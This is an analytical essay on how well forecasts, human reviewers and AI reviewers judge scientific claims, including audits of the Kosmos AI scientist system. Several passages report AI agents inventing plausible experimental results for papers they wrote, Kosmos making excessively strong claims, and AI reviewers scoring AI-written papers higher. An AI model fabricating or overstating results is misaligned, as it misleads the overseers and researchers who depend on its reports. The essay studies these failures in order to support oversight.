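The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) was open to anyone with an automated method for forecasting replications. For each claim, teams received a passage from the paper, details of the article and, where available, the p-value and effect size. They returned a probability that the claim would replicate. One claim was that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time (p = 0.006). The first two rounds used SCORE replications whose outcomes the organisers had not yet released.

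| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of the replications | SCORE | SCORE | Health behaviour project |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat a Brier score of 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth | – | 33% | 29% |

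In the first round, every team did worse than if it had answered 50% to every question, but better than random numbers, which would score about 0.33 on average. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports a median AUC of 0.53 and a median accuracy of 51%. This is surprising, because most claims came with a p-value, and the rule based on p-values had been right about 72% of the findings in the earlier replication projects. Either that rule works poorly on these claims or the teams used the p-values badly.

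The organisers then gave the teams the 132 outcomes to learn from and 130 new claims to forecast. This time all 15 teams beat 0.25. The median AUC rose to 0.66 and the median accuracy to 63%, compared with 55% for predicting that every claim would replicate. Part of the gain came from better calibration, which we would expect once teams could see how often claims in this pool replicate. But the forecasts also got much better at separating claims that replicated from those that didn't.

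Teams could enter several sets of forecasts, and the count of winners uses each team's best set, chosen after the outcomes were known, which inflates the results. Some teams may also have learned about a second-round claim from a first-round claim in the same paper, since SCORE's 274 replicated claims came from only 164 papers, unless the organisers kept all the claims from a paper in the same round. Still, the improvement is too broad to be explained by the choice of best sets, which had helped no team in round 1. According to the preprint, the top models now matched or beat earlier efforts to predict these claims, depending on the comparison set.

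The Center for Open Science says that models would need to achieve Brier scores below 0.20 consistently before automated forecasts could be a workable way to evaluate research. Suppose that half of all claims replicate, that a judge is perfectly calibrated, and that the judge's underlying scores for claims that do and don't replicate form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.66 then gives a Brier score of about 0.23, and an AUC of 0.76 gives 0.20. Even with perfect calibration, the typical second-round model would therefore miss the target unless it also learned to discriminate about as well as SCORE's human forecasters.

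Noise in the replications probably does not rule this out. In the earlier example with 545 participants per replication, a judge who knew which effects were real and gave each claim the right probability of replicating would score about 0.13.

### When the field and the base rate changed

The third round drew its claims from a different project, which replicated research on health behaviour. Seven of the 15 teams scored worse than 0.25. The Center for Open Science attributes this partly to a modest loss of resolution, but thinks poorer calibration may have mattered more. The claims with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than those forecasts implied.

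One suggested cause of the decline is that teams had become used to a replication rate of about 55%, while the rate in round 3 was 46%. This can explain only a little of the decline. If every forecast were nine points too high and otherwise perfectly calibrated, the Brier score would rise by 0.09², or 0.008. A score of 0.23 would become 0.238, which is still better than always answering 50%.

The top-rated and bottom-rated fifths of claims give another way to separate the two effects. In round 2, 55% of all claims replicated, compared with 78% of the top fifth, so a place in the top fifth multiplied the odds of replication by 2.9. If high ratings had been equally informative in round 3, where the base rate was 46%, about 71% of the top fifth would have replicated, but only 61% did. The lower base rate therefore accounts for roughly seven points of the 17-point fall, and high ratings seem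 to have been less informative about health claims. In the bottom fifth, 29% of claims replicated, which is closer to the roughly 26% expected from the same calculation.

With only 41 claims, chance could account for much of this. A model whose true Brier score is 0.23 would often score 0.02 higher or lower. Every team forecast the same claims, so an unlucky set would worsen many teams' scores at once. A team's top-rated fifth contained only about eight claims. The Center for Open Science planned a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's own automated predictions.

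Applying one of these judges to AI-generated claims would be a much bigger change of domain than moving from social science to health behaviour. The base rate of replication could be far lower. If it were 20%, and a high rating were as informative as in round 2, only about 42% of the top-rated claims would replicate, rather than 78%.

The features may also mean something different in AI-generated reports. A judge trained on published papers may rely on the authors' citation record or the journal's standing, and a new report from an AI scientist system has neither. Adjusting the forecasts to a new base rate would not fix this, so the judge would have to be retrained on new outcomes.

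The improvement between rounds 1 and 2 suggests that outcomes from the same pool are very useful for forecasting. Similarly, an overseer could replicate a random sample of one AI system's claims and use the results to test and retrain the judge. About 100 reasonably reliable replications would establish the base rate to within ten percentage points. Learning which features predict success would probably take more, and the results might not apply to the next version of the system.

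### People and machines in one market

If machines and people make different mistakes, a combined forecast could beat both. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, tested this in April 2023 with a later version of the synthetic market. They trained its programs on 402 replication outcomes and held out 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, whose outcomes were unpublished at the time. For every claim, they ran the programs alone and a hybrid market in which researchers traded alongside them for 12 hours. For the 15 claims in economics, sociology and psychology, they also ran a market with only people.

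The machine market priced all 30 claims between 0.61 and 0.76, predicting that every one would replicate. Seventeen did, so its accuracy was 57%. The prototype had left most papers unscored, whereas Chakravorti and colleagues tuned this version to produce a realistic level of trading. The tuning may have reduced accuracy, because a program that trades on papers unlike any in its training data produces a price without adding much information. Of the 402 training outcomes, 87% came from psychology and economics and only five from education.

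Adding people spread the prices over a wider range, from 0.35 to 0.90, but hardly improved the forecasts. The table gives results calculated from the published prices, where a price above 0.50 counts as a prediction of success.

| | Machines alone | Hybrid | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all 30 claims | 17 | 16 | – |
| Brier score, all 30 claims | 0.249 | 0.246 | – |
| AUC, all 30 claims | 0.62 | 0.65 | – |
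| Correct, the 15 claims with all three markets | 8 | 7 | 9 |

Giving every claim the true base rate of 57% would also have scored 0.246. The machine market's yes-or-no answers were useless, but it may have ranked the claims slightly better than chance. Its AUC was 0.62, which with 30 claims is compatible with anything from no skill to good skill.

Chakravorti and colleagues are more positive, concluding that hybrid markets matched or beat machine markets in most fields, with marketing and education as exceptions. They base this on the mean absolute error, the average distance between the price and the outcome (1 or 0). This measure rewards overconfidence. Someone who believes a claim has a 60% chance of replicating expects an error of 0.48 if she answers 60%, but only 0.40 if she answers 100%. Hybrid prices were more extreme than machine prices, so they could do better on this measure without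 containing more information. The Brier score does not reward overconfidence, and hybrid and machine markets score almost equally on it.

The trial was small, and some people who signed up never traded. It is also weak evidence of how a hybrid built with current AI would perform, because these trading programs worked from a fixed list of features and could not read the paper's argument.

### Recognising the published result

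A well-known result from 2024 seems to contradict this weak record. Luo and colleagues built BrainBench, a test in which each question pairs the original abstract of a neuroscience paper with a version whose result has been changed but whose text is still coherent. Language models picked the original 81% of the time, compared with 63% for human neuroscientists. The models tested are now far behind the best available, so the result is of historical interest as a measure of ability, but people still cite it as evidence that AI can predict the results of experiments.

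BrainBench marks an answer as correct if it matches what the paper reported, whether or not the report was true. Suppose a laboratory tests a drug that does nothing, gets a significant improvement in memory by chance and publishes it. If the altered abstract says that the drug had no effect, a model gets the point only by picking the original, false result. A model could therefore do very well by learning what neuroscientists tend to find and publish, including their habitual errors. An overseer who used such a model to judge claims would be measuring how closely each one resembles the existing literature, and would tend to reject surprising results that are right.

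The tasks also differ in difficulty. The two abstracts in each BrainBench item describe the same experiment and differ only in the result. A forecaster in the replication competition has to compare claims about different subjects, all taken unaltered from real papers. Because journals have already accepted all of these claims, knowing what gets published doesn't help the forecaster choose between them.

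Published results are right often enough that a model must know a good deal about the brain to predict them on BrainBench, and that knowledge should help it notice implausible claims. But we need separate evidence to know how accurately a model that scores 81% on BrainBench would forecast replications.

### Models that have read the answers

A language model may also have seen the outcomes of a test during its training, since journals, news stories and textbooks report the results of the older replication projects. When asked whether a famous psychology finding will replicate, a current model may simply repeat a published report that the finding did not. A model that has memorized only 30% of the outcomes and tosses a coin for the rest will be right 65% of the time, slightly above the median accuracy in the second round of the competition, even if it has no ability to judge a new claim.

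Testers can avoid this by using outcomes that nobody has published when the models make their forecasts. The first two rounds of the competition did so, since SCORE published its main results on 1 April 2026, after teams had submitted their second-round forecasts. The third round used claims from another project. Such a test is hard to reuse because later models may have access to the results, so continued testing requires new replications.

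SCORE's papers appeared between 2009 and 2018, so even if the replication outcomes were withheld, a model that judged the papers in 2026 may have read years of follow-up studies, criticism and failed attempts to build on the findings. Using that material is legitimate, and a good human expert would do the same. But a new claim from an AI system has no such history, so accuracy on older papers may overstate how well the same model would judge new claims. To measure the difference, researchers could have models judge claims from unpublished experiments and then replicate those experiments.

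The competition also does not show how well the strongest current models can forecast. Teams could use language models, agents or older statistical methods, and the published summaries report results by team, not by method. In April 2026, Brian Nosek, who leads the Center for Open Science, told Zimmer that AI was detecting some signal but would have to be much more accurate before anyone could rely on it alone. The third-round results, which came later, are consistent with his assessment. But models have improved quickly since the first round, and a team with a better model or more outcomes to learn from could well do better than any of the 15 teams.

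## How many errors reviewers catch

People can forecast that a claim will fail without knowing what is wrong with it. A reviewer instead reads the whole report and looks for specific mistakes, which an overseer can then check herself. Nobody has a complete list of the errors in ordinary papers, so it is hard to measure how well reviewers find them. Researchers therefore run planted-error tests, in which they put known mistakes into a paper, send it to reviewers and count how many they report.

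### Nine major errors in a medical paper

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. They took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and added nine major and five minor errors to each. The trials covered topics such as medical records and communication, so reviewers needed little specialist knowledge.

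*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on a trial that 607 reviewers entered. They found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The later averages slightly overstate how well the whole group would have done, because reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 compared with 2.67).

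The number of errors caught also varied a good deal between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers and peer review, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. If all reviewers had been equally likely to catch any given error, and had caught each one independently, it would have been at most about 1.4. Some reviewers were evidently more skilled or tried harder than others, and some may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper.

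In all three papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how the researchers assigned people to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with less than 40% of the other reviewers. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors involving a study's context.

Reviewers usually made the right recommendation even though they missed most of the errors. All three papers should have been rejected, and 76% of reviewers without training recommended rejecting the second one. The rest did not, although it had nine major errors. A reviewer needs to find only one serious flaw to reject a paper, but an overseer who wants to know which of a report's results she can still use needs a much fuller list of what is wrong.

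Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If three reviewers work separately and each catches 29% of the errors, together they will catch at most 1 − 0.71³, or 64%. They reach that figure only if all the errors are equally hard to spot, because otherwise they will mostly find the same obvious ones.

After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full day of training and another received a package to study at home. On the second paper, these groups found an average of 2.96 and 3.14 major errors, compared with 2.13 for reviewers without training. On the third, about six months later, they found 3.18 and 3.37, compared with 2.71, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concludes that training may slightly improve error detection. It bases this on a single study of 418 reviewers.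 From the figures, that evidence seems to be the results for this trial's third paper, so it doesn't independently support the trial's findings.

Training also made reviewers harsher. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection. Because all the test papers were bad, we can't tell how much the training improved reviewers' judgement and how much it just lowered their opinion of whatever they read.

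The reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study, which may have made them careless or unusually careful. A few found the original articles online. They either assumed that the papers must be good, or realised that someone had tampered with them and looked harder.

### A checklist finds more and accuses more

A checklist can help much more than a day's training if the task is narrow. For *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial. Each completed an online training module and used a detailed checklist to review one real manuscript. They checked whether it fully reported eight parts of the trial, such as randomisation, blinding and harms, and whether the trial's main outcome had changed since registration, which can allow researchers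 to present a disappointing trial as a success.

Pairs of experienced researchers read each manuscript and decided which faults it contained, none of which had been planted. Chauvin and colleagues compared the pairs' decisions with the beginners' answers and with the comments of the journals' own reviewers.

| Share flagged | Usual journal review | Beginner with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that were incomplete | 20% | 86% |
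| Parts that were complete (false alarms) | 23% | 39% |
| Main outcomes that had changed | 11% | 61% |
| Main outcomes that had not changed (false alarms) | 2% | 23% |

The journals' reviewers raised concerns about complete parts of a report slightly more often than about incomplete ones, so their comments did not help distinguish the two. However, the reviewers had many other things to assess, while the beginners only had to judge completeness.

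The percentages for changed outcomes are consistent with about 36 manuscripts with a change and 83 without. On those numbers, the usual reviewers would have raised six warnings, four of them correct, and the beginners 41, 22 of them correct. An editor who can look up each trial's registration in a few minutes would prefer the beginners' 41 warnings, but she might not if each warning led to a long investigation.

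Some of the false alarms about incomplete parts may be real but unimportant gaps. The checklist flagged a part if any listed detail was missing, while the experienced researchers counted a gap only if it would hinder someone using the trial in a later review.

The study did not assign manuscripts at random to one method or the other, and it can't separate the effect of the checklist from the effects of training and a narrow task. Cochrane found that emailing reviewers a reminder to check the items on a reporting checklist probably has little or no effect on how complete the papers are. The beginners, by contrast, had to answer yes or no to every item.

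### Agreement between reviewers

Planted-error tests take a lot of work, so organisers who want to measure their reviewers' reliability often measure agreement instead. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, did this in 2014 and again in 2021. In the 2021 experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers without knowing that the papers were duplicates. They disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them (23.0%) (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). If both had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. In 2014, the committees disagreed on 25.9% of 166 papers, compared with 37.5% expected by chance.

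The disagreement rate was as low as 23% largely because both committees rejected many of the same papers. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but only 99 were on both lists. About half of the accepted papers (50.6%) would therefore have changed if the conference had repeated the process with other reviewers. The figure for 2014 was 49.5%.

Many of the disputed papers were borderline. Disagreement fell to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded cases where a committee had marked its own decision as one that could go the other way. In *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe more serious disputes, in which one committee found a significant problem, such as an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method, that the other had missed. The BMJ trial would lead us to expect this, since a reviewer who catches three errors in ten will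 often miss one that a colleague catches.

The committees disagreed most about which papers were best. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only three were the same. These choices are partly a matter of taste, because they reflect how interesting a paper is to a wide audience. Still, if an overseer asked a panel to choose the best few of an AI system's claims for laboratory testing, another panel would probably choose a quite different set.

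If each paper had one correct decision, at least one committee was wrong about each of the 203 disputed papers, so the committees' average error rate was at least 11.5%. But agreement does not put an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose two reviewers each have an independent 5% chance of catching a certain error. They will agree about it 90.5% of the time, almost always because both missed it. If each had a 50% chance, they would be much better reviewers but would agree only half the time.

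Reviewers can also agree because they share a bias. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, who sent 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals a report of a trial. Some received a version in which the treatment worked, and others received a version with the same methods that found no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version, scored its methods lower and were less likely to recommend it for publication. Two reviewers who are lenient towards positive results will tend to agree, and will both let through the kind of claim that a biased research system is most likely to produce.

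Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, found that reviewers' scores for accepted papers did not correlate with later citations. Accepted papers' scores cover a narrow range, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Citations are also a poor measure of truth. Only a little over half of the highly cited psychology findings in the forecasting study by Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated.

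### AI reviewers and the missing sentence

AI reviewers are cheap enough for an overseer to run on every claim, and researchers can test them the same way, by planting errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The first attempt was useless as a test because the errors were so basic that the models found them easily. To make the test harder, Litvak also deleted information, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

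The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, caught 71 of the 100 errors. Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing tool, caught the fewest, 30. Other general-purpose models mostly caught between 50 and 66, and rerunning the same model found no additional errors. Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026, so newer models may do better. He also cites a University of Chicago study in which the best system found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight subject areas.

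Together, the eleven systems caught 93 of the 100 errors and missed seven. If the errors had been equally hard to catch and the systems had missed them independently, fewer than one error in a thousand would have escaped all eleven. Combining different reviewers clearly helps, but less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated.

All seven were deletions. In one case, Litvak removed the authors' statements about preregistration and their assurance that they had reported every measure and exclusion. No system flagged the omission. Without those statements, a reader can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and published the best one, which is one of the main things an overseer needs to know about an AI-generated claim.

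Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments, or 51 per paper, and about seven per paper matched planted errors. The others may also be correct, because real papers have flaws of their own. All eleven systems together made about 3,600 comments, or 360 per paper, many of which presumably repeat each other. An overseer who uses all the systems needs a way to sort these comments, and checking them takes expert time. The match counts are also uncertain, because a model decided which comments matched planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions by hand.

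### Which errors AI reviewers find

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, also measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers. One was their own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies and checks citations, mathematics, numbers and general problems separately.

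The planted errors were of the same four types and ranged from subtle to blatant. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, and a blatant numerical error might be percentages that add up to more than 100. Citation errors misreport what another paper found, and general errors include contradictions between the abstract and the main text. The table gives the share of errors found, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning.

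| Type of error | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | Skepthical | OpenReviewer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18% / 58% | 27% / 60% | 47% / 53% | 0% / 0% |
| Numbers | 80% / 91% | 91% / 87% | 80% / 91% | 0% / 2% |
| Mathematics | 76% / 91% | 71% / 71% | 74% / 78% | 0% / 0% |
| General | 73% / 84% | 56% / 76% | 82% / 84% | 4% / 4% |
| All | 61% / 81% | 61% / 73% | 71% / 77% | 1% / 2% |

(GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic that can run programs, had detailed instructions here. With about 45 errors of each type in each field, differences of ten points or so are often due to chance.)

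The stronger systems were good at finding errors that a reader can confirm from the paper itself, such as two numbers that don't match. They did worse on citation errors in astrophysics, where the reviewer usually has to look up the cited paper. In machine learning, the models seem to know the literature well enough to catch many citation errors from memory. Memory would not help much with a claim that cites recent or obscure work.

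Detailed instructions more than doubled the share of errors Claude Code found. With only a one-sentence request to referee the paper, it found 29% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 34% in machine learning papers. With a 978-line set of instructions, the same model with the same tools found 61% and 73%. In the astrophysics runs, the agent with detailed instructions wrote 21 substantial programs to check the papers' calculations, while the agent with the short request read each paper and replied without writing any.

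Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, even with detailed instructions. Skepthical, which has to retrieve them, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for Claude Code. As with the human checklist, requiring a check seems to work better than allowing or encouraging it. But Skepthical also uses models from several companies, which may explain some of the difference.

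To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues ran the reviewers on unaltered copies of the same papers. A panel of AI models, with some automatic checks, then assessed each complaint the reviewers made. For most systems, the panel judged fewer than 10% of complaints to be clearly wrong. Skepthical made 106 complaints about the 15 astrophysics papers, and the panel judged about three to be clearly wrong. Complaints about mathematics were wrong much more often. Across the leading systems, 30% were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints about general problems.

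These percentages can't be compared with the false alarms in the checklist study, because Chauvin and colleagues measured the share of sound items that beginners wrongly flagged, while Zubeldia and colleagues measured the share of reviewers' flags that were wrong. By Zubeldia's measure, nearly half of the beginners' warnings about changed outcomes were false alarms.

The low rates in the AI test also need a human check. A person reviewed the panel's decisions for only one paper, and only those about which planted errors the reviewers had found. If the panel and the reviewers share a misunderstanding, the panel will count a false complaint as valid.

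For an overseer of empirical claims, the bigger limitation is that the test doesn't cover missing controls, inadequate experiments or doubtful interpretations, because it is hard to establish a right answer for them. Litvak's test includes more of these problems. In that test, Refine.ink, a commercial tool that costs about $50 per paper, was among the best at finding study design and statistical problems, but among the weakest on causal inference and on whether results generalise. Neither test had people look for the same errors. The 71% for the best AI system and the 29% for BMJ reviewers don't show that AI is better, because the papers, the errors and the reviewers' effort all differed.

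### Smaller models

OpenReviewer-8B, a small open-weight model, is the weakest system in the table. Its developers trained it on about 79,000 reviews from machine learning conferences, but it found less than 2% of the errors in machine learning papers. Another open-weight reviewer, with 14 billion parameters, found less than 3% in either field. Apparently, a model can learn to write text that resembles a review without learning to check a paper.

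Model size does not fully explain the missed errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two much larger open-weight models, with 72 and 124 billion parameters, on 145 errors in machine learning papers. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims against its results, tables and figures. Both models are well behind the current best.

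The two models caught some kinds of error far more often than others. In ordinary reviews, the larger model caught around 70% of invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with p = 0.08, and the smaller one caught between 17% and 28%. Neither caught any of the reversed trends, where accuracy fell according to the text but rose according to the tables. When the models were given the paper's figures, they found fewer errors and gave higher scores as a result. Half of the reviews they wrote without the figures still described them.

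In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to review a paper in steps, logging which claims it had verified and which questions were still open. The model found 27% of planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the best rival method. Human evaluators preferred its reviews to those of every rival, including some written by a model about 50 times larger, on three of four measures of quality. A review can therefore impress readers while missing nearly three-quarters of these errors, so an overseer shouldn't choose an AI reviewer by how thorough its reports look.

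### Scores for papers written by AI

Reviewers also give papers an overall score, which is what an overseer with thousands of claims would most like to use. The average scores from the two models Alharbi tested agreed closely with each other but did not separate good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones an average of 6.8. Working from the text alone, both models gave every group of papers an average between 7.0 and 7.2.

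Better models can tell accepted human-written papers from rejected ones to some extent, but they also seem to favour papers written by AI. In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested an AI reviewer built on GPT-5.5 on 100 human-written conference papers, half accepted and half rejected, and it got 80% of the decisions right. They then had AI agents write papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ones. The reviewer gave the AI-written papers significantly higher scores, a preference that human readers did not share.

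The result is worrying because nobody had run the experiments in the AI-written papers. They would have cost too much, so the agents made up plausible results. Li and colleagues capped the invented improvements at the size of those in the matching human-written papers, so more impressive findings do not explain the higher scores. Models from one company wrote the papers and a model from another scored them, so the scores are unlikely to reflect a model just recognising its own work. Writing style is a more likely cause. AI-written papers used language differently, and papers that an AI had polished also tended to get higher scores.

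An overseer who has tested an AI reviewer on human-written papers therefore can't assume that its scores mean the same thing for an AI scientist system's reports. The evidence comes from machine learning papers, however, and the bias may be larger or smaller in medicine or social science. Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers, which makes a high score even weaker evidence.

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, tried out AI reviewers on real submissions in which AI had done much of the research. Three AI reviewers scored 253 papers from 1 to 6 (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, and the organisers accepted 48.

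The three reviewers applied very different standards, even though they all had the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned to match human scores from another conference. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. A typical submission would have passed the cut-off of 4 if Gemini had been the only reviewer, but would have fallen far short with GPT-5 alone. The reviewers agreed somewhat better about which papers were stronger than about how good the papers were, with an average correlation of 0.48 between their scores. An overseer could correct for a consistently generous reviewer, but only by comparing its scores with a standard she trusts.

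On the 79 papers that experts also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 0.91 points, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favourable ones. Experts saw only the papers that the AI reviewers had rated highly, so the conference provides no evidence about good papers that the AI reviewers turned down.

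The AI reviewers did catch some errors. All three noticed that one paper's abstract did not match its contents, and one found a result given as 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. The organisers also ran an automatic search for every reference, which found all of them in only 44% of the submissions. An overseer can run these mechanical checks on every report, and a system that invents a reference may have been careless elsewhere too.

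### Papers with no errors to find

Finding errors in a report is a different task from deciding whether its claim is true. The BMJ test papers described real trials, and adding mistakes to the reports did not change what had happened to the patients. When a reviewer finds a serious error, the overseer loses some or all of the report's evidence for the claim. If she has no other evidence, she has to rely on the base rate for claims of that kind.

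A report can also reach a false conclusion without containing any errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, chance alone produced 45 of the 125 significant results. All 125 papers could have sound designs, correct calculations and honest authors. A reviewer who catches every error would score 100% on a planted-error test, but she would also pass all 125 papers, including the 45 with false findings.

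Reviewers can miss an error by chance, but also because nothing in the report reveals it. The two vitamin D agents reached opposite conclusions through defensible choices, and a reviewer who received only one of the reports might have found nothing to object to. If the SOD2 gene variants affect the heart by some route other than the protein, the Kosmos report's conclusion is wrong, but the report could still be internally consistent.

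Planted errors are easier to catch than problems like these because most contradict something the reviewer can look up, such as a table, a cited paper or a rule of statistics. Invented results need not contradict anything, as the AI-written papers in Li and colleagues' study showed. A report that leaves out 49 of 50 analyses doesn't contradict anything either, and in Litvak's test the errors that every system missed were all omissions. Reviewers who saw the logs and code as well as the paper would find many invented results and unreported analyses, but they would not detect an unlucky sample or a measure that is biased in the same way every time.

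## Audits of research produced by AI systems

The replication, forecasting and reviewing studies mostly examined claims by human researchers. Someone overseeing an AI scientist system would rather know how often that system's own claims hold up, and since late 2025 several groups have tried to measure this. Some had scientists redo the work behind individual statements. Others compared AI-written papers with the code that supposedly produced their results, or asked experts to grade an AI system's answer to a question the experts had already spent months on.

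### How scientists rated Kosmos

In a check run by Kosmos's developer, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and sorted them by whether they came from a data analysis, the scientific literature, or a synthesis of the two. Expert scientists then marked each statement as supported or refuted. They could not see Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited, so they had to run their own analysis or search the literature themselves. This was a sensible precaution, because someone who reads the original code can easily repeat its mistakes.

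The counts below follow from the published percentages, and the intervals show how uncertain those percentages are.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

The figure for synthesis statements, which combine data analysis and literature into a conclusion, is based on only 19 statements. The intervals are also too narrow, because all 102 statements came from three reports and one unusually bad report could have changed the result.

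The developer chose the reports for the test and wrote the instructions. Experts could at first answer "unsure", but if the reason was a badly worded or incomplete statement, the developer clarified it and asked for a definite answer. Readers of an ordinary Kosmos report do not get such clarifications. The clarifications may have raised the share of supported statements, though they could also have made some statements easier to refute.

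Even if the 79.4% accuracy figure is right, about five of the roughly 25 claims involved in each discovery in a Kosmos report would be wrong on average. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably identify the wrong ones, so a reader has a lot to check.

An example from Kosmos's developers shows how a synthesis can fail even when the calculations are right. Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of 17 mice, some of which researchers had put into a protective, hibernation-like state. For the 15 chemicals compared, its estimates were almost identical to those of the scientists who had collected the data. Kosmos then concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA) rather than making new ones. But the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and working out how fast a cell makes something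 requires measurements over time. The developers say this conclusion can't be considered definitive. Their evaluators also noticed that Kosmos tends to make "excessively strong claims".

For some discoveries, the developers had their own data analysis agent test Kosmos's claim several times on the same data. Agreement between those runs is evidence only of reproducibility. Two discoveries were also tested on new data. Kosmos had linked neuron damage in Alzheimer's disease to a decline in proteins of the extracellular matrix, the scaffolding around cells. In a separate public dataset, the genes for these proteins were less active in neurons with the disease's characteristic tangles than in neurons without them. Kosmos had also reported that, in part of the mouse brain, genes that normally keep an "eat me" signal off the cell's surface become less active in ageing neurons. A dataset from another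 research group showed the same pattern, but with smaller changes. The developers attribute the difference partly to how the other group measured gene activity. They may be right, but effects also shrank in most of the human replication projects.

### Random genes as a baseline

In an outside audit, *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) gave Kosmos three problems in radiation biology. They rebuilt the analysis behind each hypothesis it returned and checked how often randomly chosen genes would have done just as well. The second hypothesis named two genes, which they tested separately.

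| Kosmos's hypothesis | Data | Result | Random genes that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly the protective p53 system responds to radiation | 4 cell lines | correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | the same 16 | correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
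| A 12-gene score predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |
| | | concordance 0.613 | 1.7% |

The 12-gene score had a hazard ratio of 2.46, which means that a patient whose score is one point higher has about two and a half times the risk of recurrence at any given time. With that ratio and a p-value of 0.007, the score would look like a discovery in most papers. As a baseline, Nusrat and Nusrat then picked 12 genes at random, averaged them into a score, fitted the same model, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than a third of the random scores had a hazard ratio at least as extreme.

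The p-value correctly tests whether the score is related to recurrence, which it probably is. But many genes become more active when a tumour is growing quickly, and fast-growing tumours tend to return sooner, so a handful of genes picked at random will often predict recurrence too. The hazard ratio is therefore not evidence that Kosmos's 12 genes are special.

Kosmos's result looks better on the concordance index, the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher score relapses first. Few random scores matched its 0.613. This may be the fairer comparison, because a hazard ratio depends on the units of the score. A random score that hardly varies between patients can have a large hazard ratio per point without separating them well. Nusrat and Nusrat call the 12-gene result ambiguous, which seems right.

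They call the DNA-repair hypothesis false, which is too strong. Even a perfect correlation across four cell lines would have had a p-value of 0.083, so these data could neither support nor refute the hypothesis. The mistake was presenting a pattern in so few cell lines as a finding.

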